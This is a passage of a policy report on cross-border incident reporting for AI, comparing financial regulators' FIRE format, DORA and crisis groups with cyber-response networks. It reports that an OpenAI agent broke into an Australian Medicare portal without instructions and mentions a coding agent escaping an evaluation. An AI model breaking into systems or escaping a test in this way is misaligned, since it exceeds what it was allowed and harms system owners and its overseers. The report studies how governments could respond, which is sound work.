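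OpenAI's real email contained a good part of this. In it, OpenAI described how the agent had got in and what it had read, reported no evidence of continuing access, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email was reasonable as a report of a software flaw to a website's owner. Its worst faults were that it was sent too late and to the wrong address, and a reporting form can't fix the lateness.

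Some of the fields would still have changed what Australian officials did. Services Australia treated the breach as a cyber incident and rated its impact "low". When a ministerial aide asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its head of cyber security replied that it had not, because his team had first concentrated on verifying and repairing the flaw. That was sensible, but the process included no prompt to consider whether an agent's decision to break in might interest AI specialists, even if the files it took were of little interest. A "yes" in field 4 could automatically send a copy of the report to the institute.

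Field 2 is included because OpenAI's briefing came some time after the company offered it. The tabled documents show that the signals directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September and helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for the following week, twelve days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates Services Australia's first contact with the company to 22 September. That is probably the date of the call, since the documents also record earlier discussions on 19 September.

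The time zone in field 5 prevents confusion over dates. Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, while the tabled documents date it to 19 June. Both dates are right because it was still 18 June in the United States. An engineer who searched the portal's logs for the wrong day could have concluded that nothing had happened.

The draft has no severity score. Services Australia rated the breach "low" on 15 September, but about a week later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" about it. Services Australia was judging what the AI agent had taken, while Albanese was judging what it had been able and willing to do. Fields 3, 4 and 8 give a recipient enough information to make either judgement, which a rating of "low" does not.

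The three options in field 8 keep readers from misinterpreting "no evidence of harm", which can mean either that engineers searched the logs and found none or that nobody has looked yet. A minister who repeats the phrase in public will usually assume that engineers have searched.

Field 10 states who may see the warning. Cyber-incident teams already have marking rules for this. Staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would go public before the government was ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. A short embargo is justified until the flaw is fixed. After that, the restriction could be used to spare both sides embarrassment, so it should have an end date.

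### Reporting in stages

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it had meant to finish investigating before it gave Australian agencies the details, and concedes that it should have shared its early findings. The recipient of a report has to investigate too, and Services Australia spent several days checking that the flaw existed before it closed the portal. If OpenAI had sent what it knew in August, the two investigations could have run at the same time.

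In staged reporting, the sender first gives the few facts needed to act, then adds to them as it learns more, and explains the cause at the end. Financial authorities have built a common reporting format that works this way. Under the EU Code, a developer follows its initial report with an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Four weeks is a long time for another government to wait during a crisis, so between governments each report should instead give the time of the next one.

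Early reports will contain mistakes. A government might close a hospital system because of a warning that its sender withdraws the next morning, and may stop reacting after the third such warning. Senders can limit the damage by stating how sure they are, numbering each version and marking the fields that have changed. Recipients should be able to ask for a correction without treating the first version as a lie. False alarms will still happen, but the alternative in the Medicare case was a polished account that came at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about an open flaw.

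A first warning can also leave out the most contentious facts. The ten fields don't cover why the agent's safeguards failed, which engineer approved the test or whether anyone had ignored an earlier warning. Investigators need those facts, but an official can close the portal without them. Leaving them for the final report gives a company's lawyers less reason to delay the first warning.

### Should a candid report protect the company that sends it?

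Two of Australia's 18 recommendations could work against each other. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for AI developers and others who promptly disclose incidents and near misses. Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. If a developer admitted that it had run an agent without the usual safeguards, the admission would help other governments judge the danger, but prosecutors might also use it as evidence against the developer.

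The recommended compromise is what Australian law calls limited use: regulators may not use the information in a company's report to penalise it, but they may investigate independently and penalise it for what they find. The parliamentary committee's October letter to the prime minister proposed this for information that companies volunteer. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the final report recommends it for information that companies must give certain authorities. HeadTopics reported in November that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties, but Piper Alderman found no such promise in the official announcement of the new duties. The government has only accepted the recommendation to explore limited use.

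Limited use is narrower than a safe harbour that forgives the conduct itself, which is closer to what American aviation offers. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The system works partly because NASA receives a very large number of reports and removes the names from them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could easily work out which one had filed an anonymous report about a coding agent that escaped from a large evaluation.

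The case for protecting companies that report is strongest for events that outsiders would never discover. Anthropic could have deleted the record of the false tip, and the Philadelphia police would have kept treating it as spam. Fear of punishment could also discourage companies from reviewing old test runs. Both the Medicare breach and the false tip came to light because a developer reviewed its own records.

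Opponents can reply that these companies already have too little to fear. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics, and OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. A generous safe harbour would also invite abuse, because a company could run a reckless test and then report it within the deadline to avoid punishment.

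Limited-use protection answers most of this objection if it has conditions. The protection should lapse if the report is late or misleading, and it should never cover the harm itself. A regulator that learns of a break-in from a protected report could still demand the logs and punish the company for what they show. This rightly makes the protection less useful to a guilty company, but it may also bring in fewer reports than full immunity would. There is no good evidence yet on how many fewer reports AI developers would file.

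Domestic proposals do not address what happens when a report crosses a border. An Australian rule limiting how a report can be used binds only Australian regulators. If Australia passed a protected report to another government, prosecutors or plaintiffs there could use it as ordinary evidence. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit from a non-profit group over the Hugging Face breach. Companies would soon write every report to limit their legal risk in the strictest country that might receive it. Governments could prevent this by agreeing to use a shared minimum report only to respond to the incident, and to gather their own evidence if they want to punish someone. Some countries would have to change their laws to do this, because officials cannot always promise that a court will exclude a report.

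Employees need protection for a different reason, because they may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. Former employees of AI companies told a British parliamentary committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting and weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in British safeguards. California's SB 53 already forbids retaliation against certain employees who disclose serious dangers to the authorities. But it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens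 to notice an odd log entry may not be protected.

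## What does coordination between financial authorities show?

Financial authorities already have much of what an AI warning system would need, including shared definitions, a common report form and standing groups that each plan for the failure of a particular company. Most of it comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009, after the banking crisis. The FSB brings together authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the US and China, and consults about 70 others through regional groups (FSB, 2025).

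The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cannot make law. Its reports carry a notice that its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". Members agree on a standard, each decides how to put it into its own rules, and the FSB publishes reviews of their progress.

### Up to 14 forms for one attack

A case study in the FSB's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) describes a large international bank's first 72 hours of a cyber incident. The bank has to telephone at least five authorities, write seven to 13 reports, fill in 12 to 14 forms and enter details into five to nine online portals. The small team that has to check the wording is also trying to stop the attack. These figures cover only financial authorities, so reports to other agencies would be extra.

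Each authority had designed its own form, and the G20 asked the FSB to make the forms more alike. The work also covered vocabulary, because the FSB considers a "common language" necessary for reporting rules to converge. Its Cyber Lexicon, first published in 2018 and updated in 2023, gives authorities and banks the same definitions. Officials who deal with AI could not use the lexicon unchanged, because it defines a "threat actor" as a person, group or organisation believed to have malicious intent. An AI agent that breaks into a server without instructions does not fit that definition.

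The 2023 report makes 16 recommendations, including that authorities adopt common formats, ask for reports in phases, illustrate their thresholds with examples and work together on the legal barriers to sharing reports across borders. Hong Kong's monetary authority already gives banks examples of the kinds of incident it generally expects to hear about and the kinds it does not. Governments could do the same for AI, using cases such as the Hugging Face breach.

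The FSB did not propose a uniform rule, which it considered neither feasible nor preferable. Authorities have different mandates, so they want to hear about an incident at different points. Banks also differ in size, and a threshold that suits a global bank would miss nearly every incident at a small one. The FSB instead aimed for convergence, which in practice means reducing the differences that serve no purpose and leaving the rest. This puts convergence somewhere between harmonisation and interoperability.

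Authorities share reports with one another less systematically than they collect them. The FSB found that most prefer agreements between two authorities, which produce "a patchwork of idiosyncratic engagements". Where an agreement exists and covers the information, few obstacles to sharing remain. But even authorities that know each other well have mostly arranged to share in pairs, and each pair needs its own agreement.

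### How FIRE works

The FSB worked with banks and other firms for 18 months on a common form. It published the result in April 2025, in the FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). FIRE covers cyber-attacks and other operational failures, such as a broken payment system. It defines 87 items of information in four groups:

- reporting details, meaning who is reporting, to whom, and whom to call;
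- incident details, meaning what happened and when;
- an assessment of the impact;
- closure, meaning the cause, the lessons and the remedies.

A firm supplies these items in three phases, and the number it must supply grows as it learns more.

| Phase | Essential items | What the phase adds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report, incident still open | 19 | Contact details, a title and description, the incident's status and its severity |
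| Intermediate report | 33 | The type of incident, how the firm discovered it, the services and customers affected, and what the firm has done |
| Final report | 48 | The cause, the lessons, the remedies and which other bodies the firm has told |

Fifteen of the 19 items in the initial report concern the message itself or the people sending and receiving it. Only four describe the incident: its status, title, description and severity. The FSB kept the number low because a firm knows little at the start and should spend its time responding to the incident rather than reporting it.

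The FSB marks 39 of the 87 items as optional, and each authority decides which of them to collect. An authority that wants to align fully with FIRE must include every essential item and add none of its own. It can translate field names if their meaning stays the same. Authorities can also adopt only part of the format. Even if none adopted it, the FSB says, firms could use it to translate between existing forms.

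Some of FIRE's design would suit AI incidents well. It separates the event from its cause because many older forms confused the two. "Phishing", for instance, is a method of attack, while the event a supervisor needs to know about may be a data breach. A firm doesn't have to state the cause until the final report. Gomez and colleagues' escalation criteria for AI begin with the cause, but a FIRE-style report could go out before the cause was established.

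FIRE also has fields for forwarding a report from one authority to another. Suppose a bank reports to authority A, which forwards the report to authority C. A adds its own name as sender and C's as recipient, so that C knows the report came through A, not directly from the bank. A should also tell the bank that it has forwarded the report. These fields are voluntary, and they work only if A and C already have an agreement to share information.

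The severity scale runs from "nil" to "extreme" and depends on how the firm is responding. "Medium" means the firm has activated its crisis arrangements, and "high" means its most senior crisis team has taken over. This avoids some of the difficulty of scoring harm, because a recipient can check who is in charge. But a firm that underestimates an incident will give it a low score. Services Australia at first handled the Medicare breach as a routine repair, so the breach would probably have scored low on this scale as well.

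Other choices in FIRE would cause problems for AI incidents. The time of the incident and the list of affected countries are optional in every reporting phase. A supervisor can phone the bank for these details, but a foreign government searching its own logs needs them in the report. FIRE also defines an operational incident as an event with an adverse impact, which excludes an AI agent's escape from a test if it does no damage.

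FIRE gives authorities a common form for incident reports but sets no common trigger or deadline for reporting. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the FSB, describes FIRE as a step towards "global harmonization" in spirit, but also says that authorities can adopt it in full or in part.

### Adoption in Britain and Singapore

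The FSB received 16 responses to its consultation on FIRE, all from the financial industry. Its *Summary of document history* (2025) reports broad support. Supporting a format takes little effort, so the better evidence is which authorities have changed their own forms.

Singapore's monetary authority put key elements of FIRE into its incident template, which came into use in February 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026). Britain's three financial authorities published a joint reporting regime in March 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, amended its report fields to reflect FIRE, according to its *PS7/26* (2026). It also replaced three planned reports with a single form that a firm updates in three phases and can send to two regulators at once.

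The British regime applies from 18 March 2027, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *PS26/2* (2026). That is almost four years after the FSB published the concept of FIRE. Singapore moved faster and changed its template within ten months of the final format. The British timetable suggests that a shared AI report won't necessarily arrive quickly just because it is voluntary. Regulators spent much of that time consulting firms and changing what firms must file, though, and two governments that only want to exchange warnings could skip that step.

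### DORA's thresholds

The European Union chose to harmonise its rules through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The Act has applied directly to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in all member states since January 2025, a little over four years after the European Commission proposed it. FIRE will have taken about as long to reach British banks. The comparison slightly favours DORA, because the EU has a legislature that can bind its members.

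Under the rules that supplement DORA, a firm has to report a "major" incident. The incident must affect critical services, and normally it must also pass at least two of several thresholds, including these:

- it affects more than 10 per cent of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients;
- it lasts longer than 24 hours, or stops a service that supports a critical function for more than two hours;
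- it has an impact in at least two member states;
- it costs the firm more than €100,000.

A successful malicious break-in that could lead to a loss of data can count without meeting a second threshold. If an AI agent broke into a bank without instructions, the bank would have to decide whether an intrusion with no attacker behind it was malicious.

DORA treats geographic spread as only one of several signs that an incident is serious, so it avoids the oversensitive spread criterion that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI.

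The firm must send its first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If it recognises only later that the incident is major, it has four hours from that moment, so a firm that is slow to classify an incident can still report late.

The PRA considered and rejected thresholds like DORA's. Some firms had asked for fixed numbers because they feared that a judgement-based rule would lead to too many reports, while others wanted to leave the judgement entirely to firms. The PRA kept a test based on whether an incident puts financial stability, the firm's soundness or insurance policyholders at risk, arguing that the same incident can affect two firms very differently. A British firm should normally report within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets the test and need not report near misses.

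Suppose a bank's payment service fails for three hours and 120,000 customers cannot pay. In the EU, the bank has to report the failure if the service is critical, because it passes the thresholds for affected clients and downtime. In Britain, a large bank could reasonably decide that three hours did not endanger its soundness or the financial system, and so not report it. The two authorities could therefore use the same form and still hear about different events. FIRE makes their reports easier to compare, but it does not show either authority which incidents were not reported to the other.

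DORA also requires national authorities to pass details of a major incident to the European supervisory authorities, which assess whether the incident matters to other member states and notify the authorities there. FIRE leaves this step to voluntary agreements, and California's SB 53 does not require forwarding incident details to foreign governments. The forwarding duty is probably the part of DORA most worth copying for AI, and states could adopt it without copying DORA's thresholds.

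Some firms told the PRA that DORA, the EU's harmonised rules, had cost them much more to implement than the PRA expected its own rules to cost. These firms had an interest in reporting high costs, and the PRA noted that they offered no new quantitative evidence that would change its estimate.

### Lehman Brothers and Fortis

Knowing from incident reports that something has gone wrong helps authorities little if they have not agreed on what to do next, as the failure of Lehman Brothers showed in September 2008. The American investment bank had nearly 3,000 legal entities in about 50 countries. US officials spent the weekend before it failed trying to arrange a sale to Barclays, a British bank. But Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades, and the British regulator would not waive the requirement. British and American officials later disagreed about how clearly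 the British side had warned of this.

Lehman filed for bankruptcy in New York on Monday 15 September. The group had managed its cash centrally from New York, so its main London company had no money to open for business and went into administration the same morning. Insolvency officials in different countries then took control of different parts of the group, each with a duty to the creditors of their own part. In 2009, many of these officials agreed on a protocol for sharing information, but the London administrators did not sign it.

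Even a highly public warning did not reach everyone who had to act. On the day Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Germany's state-owned development bank sent it about €300 million because nobody had stopped a scheduled payment.

Two weeks later, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed on a €11.2 billion rescue of Fortis, a bank that operated in all three countries. The joint rescue lasted five days before the Dutch government bought the bank's Dutch businesses. The three neighbours had long experience of working together and their supervisors knew the bank well, but the countries had no agreement on who would bear the losses.

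### Crisis management groups

After these failures, authorities began to plan for the collapse of individual banks. The FSB's *Key Attributes*, a standard that G20 leaders endorsed in 2011, calls for a crisis management group for each globally important bank. Each group brings together authorities, including supervisors, central banks and finance ministries, from the bank's home country and the main foreign countries where it operates, known as host countries.

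The group prepares a plan for "resolution", which means dealing with a failing bank in an orderly way while its essential services keep running. It also agrees on how members will share information before and during a crisis. National laws remain different, and the agreements are usually not legally binding. They are useful because they make officials find out early what the others can and cannot do, such as whether a regulator can waive a shareholder vote.

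The group includes only the countries that matter most to the bank as a whole, so a small country may be left out even if the bank dominates its economy. An AI version of the group could have the same problem. Australia might not be among an American developer's main markets, but an agent still broke into its Medicare portal, among other systems.

### The Credit Suisse weekend

Credit Suisse was the first globally important bank whose collapse tested these arrangements. Customers had been withdrawing large sums since October 2022. On Sunday 19 March 2023, the Swiss government announced that UBS, the country's other large bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs.

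Prior agreement helped a good deal. Swiss authorities had worked for years with their American and British counterparts in the bank's crisis management group, and contact became closer in the months before the rescue. The FSB's review of the 2023 bank failures concluded that this cooperation had helped, and that the authorities could have carried out a resolution instead of the sale. On the same Sunday, six central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, announced that they would offer banks dollars daily instead of weekly. They could do this at once because they had set up the necessary currency lines years earlier.

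The FSB was reviewing its own framework, however, and the resolution plan remains untested because Switzerland chose not to use it. The government instead used emergency law to push through the sale of Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders. A Swiss-led solution was probably inevitable, since the Swiss state and its central bank provided the guarantees and most of the money. Credit Suisse's borrowing from the central bank peaked at 168 billion francs.

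The Swiss regulator also ordered the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. The bondholders got nothing, while shareholders, who usually lose their money first, received shares in UBS. The next morning, EU authorities and the Bank of England publicly assured investors that in their own jurisdictions, shareholders would bear losses first. Despite years of joint planning, the authorities had no common rule for who bears losses first, and foreign authorities could not veto the Swiss decision. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

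If an American developer had to shut down a model on which foreign hospitals depended, a similar group could ensure that the hospitals' governments heard about the shutdown early and had a plan. The US would still decide when to shut the model down and whose service to restore first. States that want a say in those decisions need to negotiate it separately.

Financial authorities have also been slow to implement what they agreed, even though they remember the crisis that led to the rules. After 15 years, only four of the 19 jurisdictions that the FSB assessed in 2026 fully complied with the *Key Attributes* standard on temporary public funding for failing banks. The EU's banking union was not one of them, according to *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech by the chair of the EU's Single Resolution Board, published by the FSB. Another FSB review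 attributes uneven implementation mainly to national legal frameworks, market structure and politics, but partly to the way the FSB drafts its policies.

### Mythos and the letter to the G20

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it withheld from public release because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. In internal tests the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), argues that the main danger for finance is scale. Many banks run the same software, so an attacker with such a model could exploit one flaw at all of them at once.

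Later that month the FSB was gathering information about Mythos from its members to share more widely with regulators and central banks. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said the aim was that "everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal. He saw no immediate attack or crisis. Officials were also concerned that financial systems outside the US were at a disadvantage because they had little access to Mythos.

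This was a quick response for an international body. The FSB did not need a new forum, because its representatives were already meeting that week alongside the IMF and the World Bank. But it had no power to demand access to the model, so it could only pass on what its members knew or what Anthropic chose to tell them.

In a letter dated 28 August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". He said it could undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on a few technology suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal",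 meaning machines with nothing installed on them.

Bailey also called on governments to support the safe release of AI models as a priority. The FSB could do little more than ask, because its mandate is finance. It said that it was considering what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026).

In October the FSB published 12 practices for the responsible use of AI by financial institutions. They include putting AI-related cyber scenarios into exercises and managing dependence on outside AI suppliers. The FSB describes them as a flexible toolkit, not as minimum standards. A bank could use them to negotiate better terms with an AI developer, but they place no duty on the developer.

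### What financial authorities have that AI authorities lack

An AI crisis would resemble a banking crisis. Frontier developers, like global banks, have a home state with the most power over them and many host states that could suffer if they fail. Trouble can also spread through a shared supplier. On 20 October 2026, a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted services at several institutions, including card payments and cash withdrawals at the financial app Revolut.

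Financial and AI authorities may both have to act before they know the facts. A bank supervisor, for example, could face a cyber-attack that makes a bank's data unreliable while customers are withdrawing their money. The bank could fail if the supervisor waits for reliable figures, but a supervisor who acts without them could close a healthy bank. Officials who prepare for such decisions would be useful advisers on AI, despite the differences between the fields.

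The largest difference is that banks need a licence. A supervisor can demand a bank's records, restrict its business and ultimately close it, so ignoring a reporting form is a serious risk for a bank. FIRE could deal mainly with the form itself because most of its users already had a legal duty to report. The US has no comparable licence for frontier AI developers and no federal duty for them to report, so a form like FIRE would achieve much less there.

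Financial supervisors have also known one another for years. They meet regularly, oversee the same banks and have learned which colleagues keep information confidential. According to the FSB, authorities' willingness to share information depends partly on this experience, and multilateral arrangements tend to form among authorities that already trust one another. New AI offices could copy the agreements in a few months, but they would need joint exercises and some real incidents to build the same trust.

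Emergency lending is harder to replicate for AI incidents. A central bank can lend to a bank that is losing deposits, and the promise of a loan may be enough to stop the withdrawals, but a loan cannot resolve an AI incident. Governments could offer engineers, spare computing capacity or a replacement service, which would help a hospital whose software had failed but would not recover a stolen model.

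Bank rescues can also make use of weekends, when most markets are closed. Officials dealing with Lehman, Fortis and Credit Suisse had until Monday morning to find an answer. A crisis involving AI agents would not offer this pause, because the agents work through the weekend. Adrian and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber-attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they broke into to others on the same network. Two days is fast for agreeing a bank rescue but far too slow for an attack of that kind, so members of a crisis group would have to decide beforehand what each of them may do without asking the rest.

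## What does coordination on cyber incidents show?

Teams that respond to cyber incidents have warned one another across borders for more than thirty years. In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and the US government paid for a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Other teams followed, but they struggled to coordinate when another worm spread through NASA's network in 1989. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 837 member teams in 115 countries, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The members come from governments, companies and universities.

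Most states also have a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which coordinates the response at home and answers foreign teams. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists about 145 states that had one in August 2025. The share of states with a team ranges from 96 per cent in Europe to 43 per cent in Oceania, with Africa at 59 per cent. States have never agreed on what a national CSIRT is. Some teams serve the whole country and others only part of it, and their legal powers differ widely.

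National cyber response teams can work together without identical laws, partly because they describe themselves in the same way. Since 1998 the internet's standards body has had a template in which a team states whom it serves, what authority it has, and how to reach it. NCSC-FI, Finland's national team, uses the template's headings on its website and directs other response teams to its telephone numbers, email addresses and encryption keys. AI authorities could fill in a similar page this month. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the agency that ran the portal. That agency did not tell Australia's signals directorate, which runs the national cyber-response centre, until five days later.

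### Who may see a warning, and in what form

Teams lose control of a warning once they send it, so they label it to show what recipients may do with it. British officials devised the Traffic Light Protocol for this purpose in the early 2000s. FIRST maintains the definitions, and the current version has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
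| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The labels have no legal force, and a court order or a freedom-of-information law can override them. The main risk for a team that ignores them is that other teams will stop sending it information. This does little to deter a team that does not expect to need help, but it works among teams that deal with one another every month.

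Much of what teams exchange goes directly between computers. Structured Threat Information eXpression (STIX) is a language for describing threats, and Trusted Automated eXchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is a protocol for sending those descriptions over the web. A STIX record can contain the address of a server that attackers use, the sender's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and a Traffic Light label. The sender can later update or revoke the record, for example to correct a mistaken warning. Fysarakis, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2022), in *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres*, call STIX the most comprehensive standard of its kind that they know of.

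A good format doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The US government runs a free service that distributes threat information in STIX. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93 per cent in two years, partly because an important contributor had stopped sending them. AI authorities should therefore count the warnings sent in a shared format, as well as the governments that adopt it.

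### A warning from Finland to Brazil

Suppose an energy company in Finland finds a malicious program on a computer that controls its equipment. EU law gives the company 24 hours to send NCSC-FI an early warning. NCSC-FI's analysts study the program and find that it takes commands from a server. They write a STIX record with the server's address, leave out the company's name, mark the record TLP:AMBER and place it on a TAXII server that other trusted teams can read.

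The analysts also see signs of a second victim in Brazil. They look up CERT.br, a Brazilian national team, in FIRST's directory and phone it. Unlike NCSC-FI, which is part of a government agency, CERT.br belongs to a non-profit organisation and can't order a company to do anything. But it knows whom to call at the Brazilian energy company, and the AMBER label allows it to warn that company but not the press. The company blocks the server's address and disconnects the infected computer. CERT.br then reports the sighting to NCSC-FI, which now knows that the attack is not confined to Finland.

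The two teams need a common way of writing the address, the same understanding of AMBER, and a working telephone number. Brazil doesn't need the EU's reporting law. But the arrangement depends on the Brazilian company wanting to protect itself. If its managers ignored the call, CERT.br could only call again or find an authority that could compel them.

Many real warnings go less smoothly. Dominioni and Hinkel gathered the views of 12 national teams, which reported language barriers, conflicting privacy laws, different ways of classifying incidents and slow domestic procedures. Some teams answer a foreign request only when the incident is spreading to their own country, or share information only in return for something. Staff turnover also weakens cooperation, because much of the trust is between individuals who know each other. A written agreement stays in force when an official changes jobs,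 but the new official may not get an answer as quickly.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread by itself from one computer to the next, reaching more than 200,000 in about 150 countries.

The most useful warnings came weeks before the attack. WannaCry used a flaw in Windows that the NSA, a US intelligence agency, had found and kept secret. The agency reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of its own tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. Britain's NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's computer systems, told hospitals on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the fix.

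Britain's National Audit Office found that the 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts and estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Every infected organisation was running a version of Windows that lacked Microsoft's security patch or that Microsoft no longer supported. The health department had a plan for a cyber-attack but had never rehearsed it with local hospitals. Nobody knew at first who was in charge, and staff who had lost their email used WhatsApp.

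Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in south-west England, stopped WannaCry's spread by accident when he registered a domain name. Before locking any files, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned, and shut itself down if it got an answer. Hutchins noticed the name in a copy of the program and registered it for about $11, about seven hours after the attack began, because he wanted to count the infected computers that contacted it. Most new copies of WannaCry then shut down before doing harm.

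National teams responded during those seven hours. Spain's government response team published an alert the same day, after the attack hit the telephone company Telefónica and other firms. The EU's network of national teams used its standard cooperation procedures in a real incident for the first time. Hutchins sent the internet addresses of infected machines to the FBI and to Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that passes such data to national teams, so that they could notify the owners.

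Coordination therefore helped victims understand the attack, find infected machines and repair them, but it didn't stop the worm. Without WannaCry's domain check, the teams would have had to rely on thousands of organisations to install a patch they had already ignored for 59 days. More warnings would have done little for a hospital that lacked the staff to act on the warnings it had already received.

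The person who stopped the spread held no public office. Another researcher had shared a copy of the program with him, and he needed no permission to register a domain. A network for AI incidents that admitted only governments would leave out people like him, who may be the first to understand what a system is doing.

### Connecting governments

The EU has separate networks for the technical and political sides of a cyber incident. The CSIRTs Network connects computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), whose staff can share server addresses but can't decide whether to close a border crossing or ask another country for help. EU-CyCLONe (the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network) connects the national officials who manage a crisis and brief ministers. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also requires organisations in important sectors, such as energy, health and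 transport, to report significant incidents. If an incident affects other member states, the authorities that receive the report must tell those states without undue delay.

Under NIS2, an incident is "large-scale" if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. The capacity test would also suit AI incidents, because a state can apply it before anyone knows the cause. The technical network has handled real incidents since WannaCry, but the public evidence about EU-CyCLONe comes mostly from exercises, such as the annual Blue OLEx for senior officials. These exercises show that the officials can reach one another, but they show less about what governments would share if a real attack embarrassed one of them.

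Police have their own network under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with about 80 parties. Each party must have a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. If police in Portugal trace an attack to a rented server in Canada whose owner deletes its logs every week, the Portuguese contact point can ask its Canadian counterpart to have the logs preserved for at least 60 days while lawyers prepare the formal request to see them. AI investigators will also need a way to have records preserved quickly, since a developer's records of what an agent did may be the only evidence. Police use the network, but there is little public data on how many requests it handles or how fast each country answers.

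The newest channel is the UN's directory of contact points, in which each state can list a diplomat and a technical official. UN expert groups proposed contact points and a directory of them in 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026). The directory opened in May 2024 with 92 states, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024), and had more than 120 by October 2025, according to its *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). After the 2015 proposal, states took about nine years to create a voluntary contact list that they had already agreed to in principle.

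The UN checks the directory with "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact point takes to answer a test message (UNIDIR, 2023). These tests can find a dead telephone number, but they can't show whether a state would use the directory in a crisis. In July 2026, Argentina told other states that the directory's success also depends on whether they have the confidence to use it, according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Tonga supported the directory too, but it credited its existing relationships with partners for the rapid help it received when its health system was attacked the previous year.

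Vanuatu had a more practical worry, that in a small administration the same few officials have to run every channel. It already takes part in the UN directory, regional arrangements and contacts between response teams, and a new UN cybercrime treaty provides for another round-the-clock network. Australia asked states not to overwhelm one another's contact points with requests. A separate AI directory would add to this burden, so a small state should be able to list its existing cyber contact point for AI as well, as long as the person on duty knows which colleague understands AI systems.

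### The cost of incompatible rules

Incompatible rules cause trouble even inside one country. When Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, it also ordered a study of existing federal reporting rules. The Department of Homeland Security published the results in September 2023. It counted 45 requirements in force across 22 agencies, and seven more proposed.

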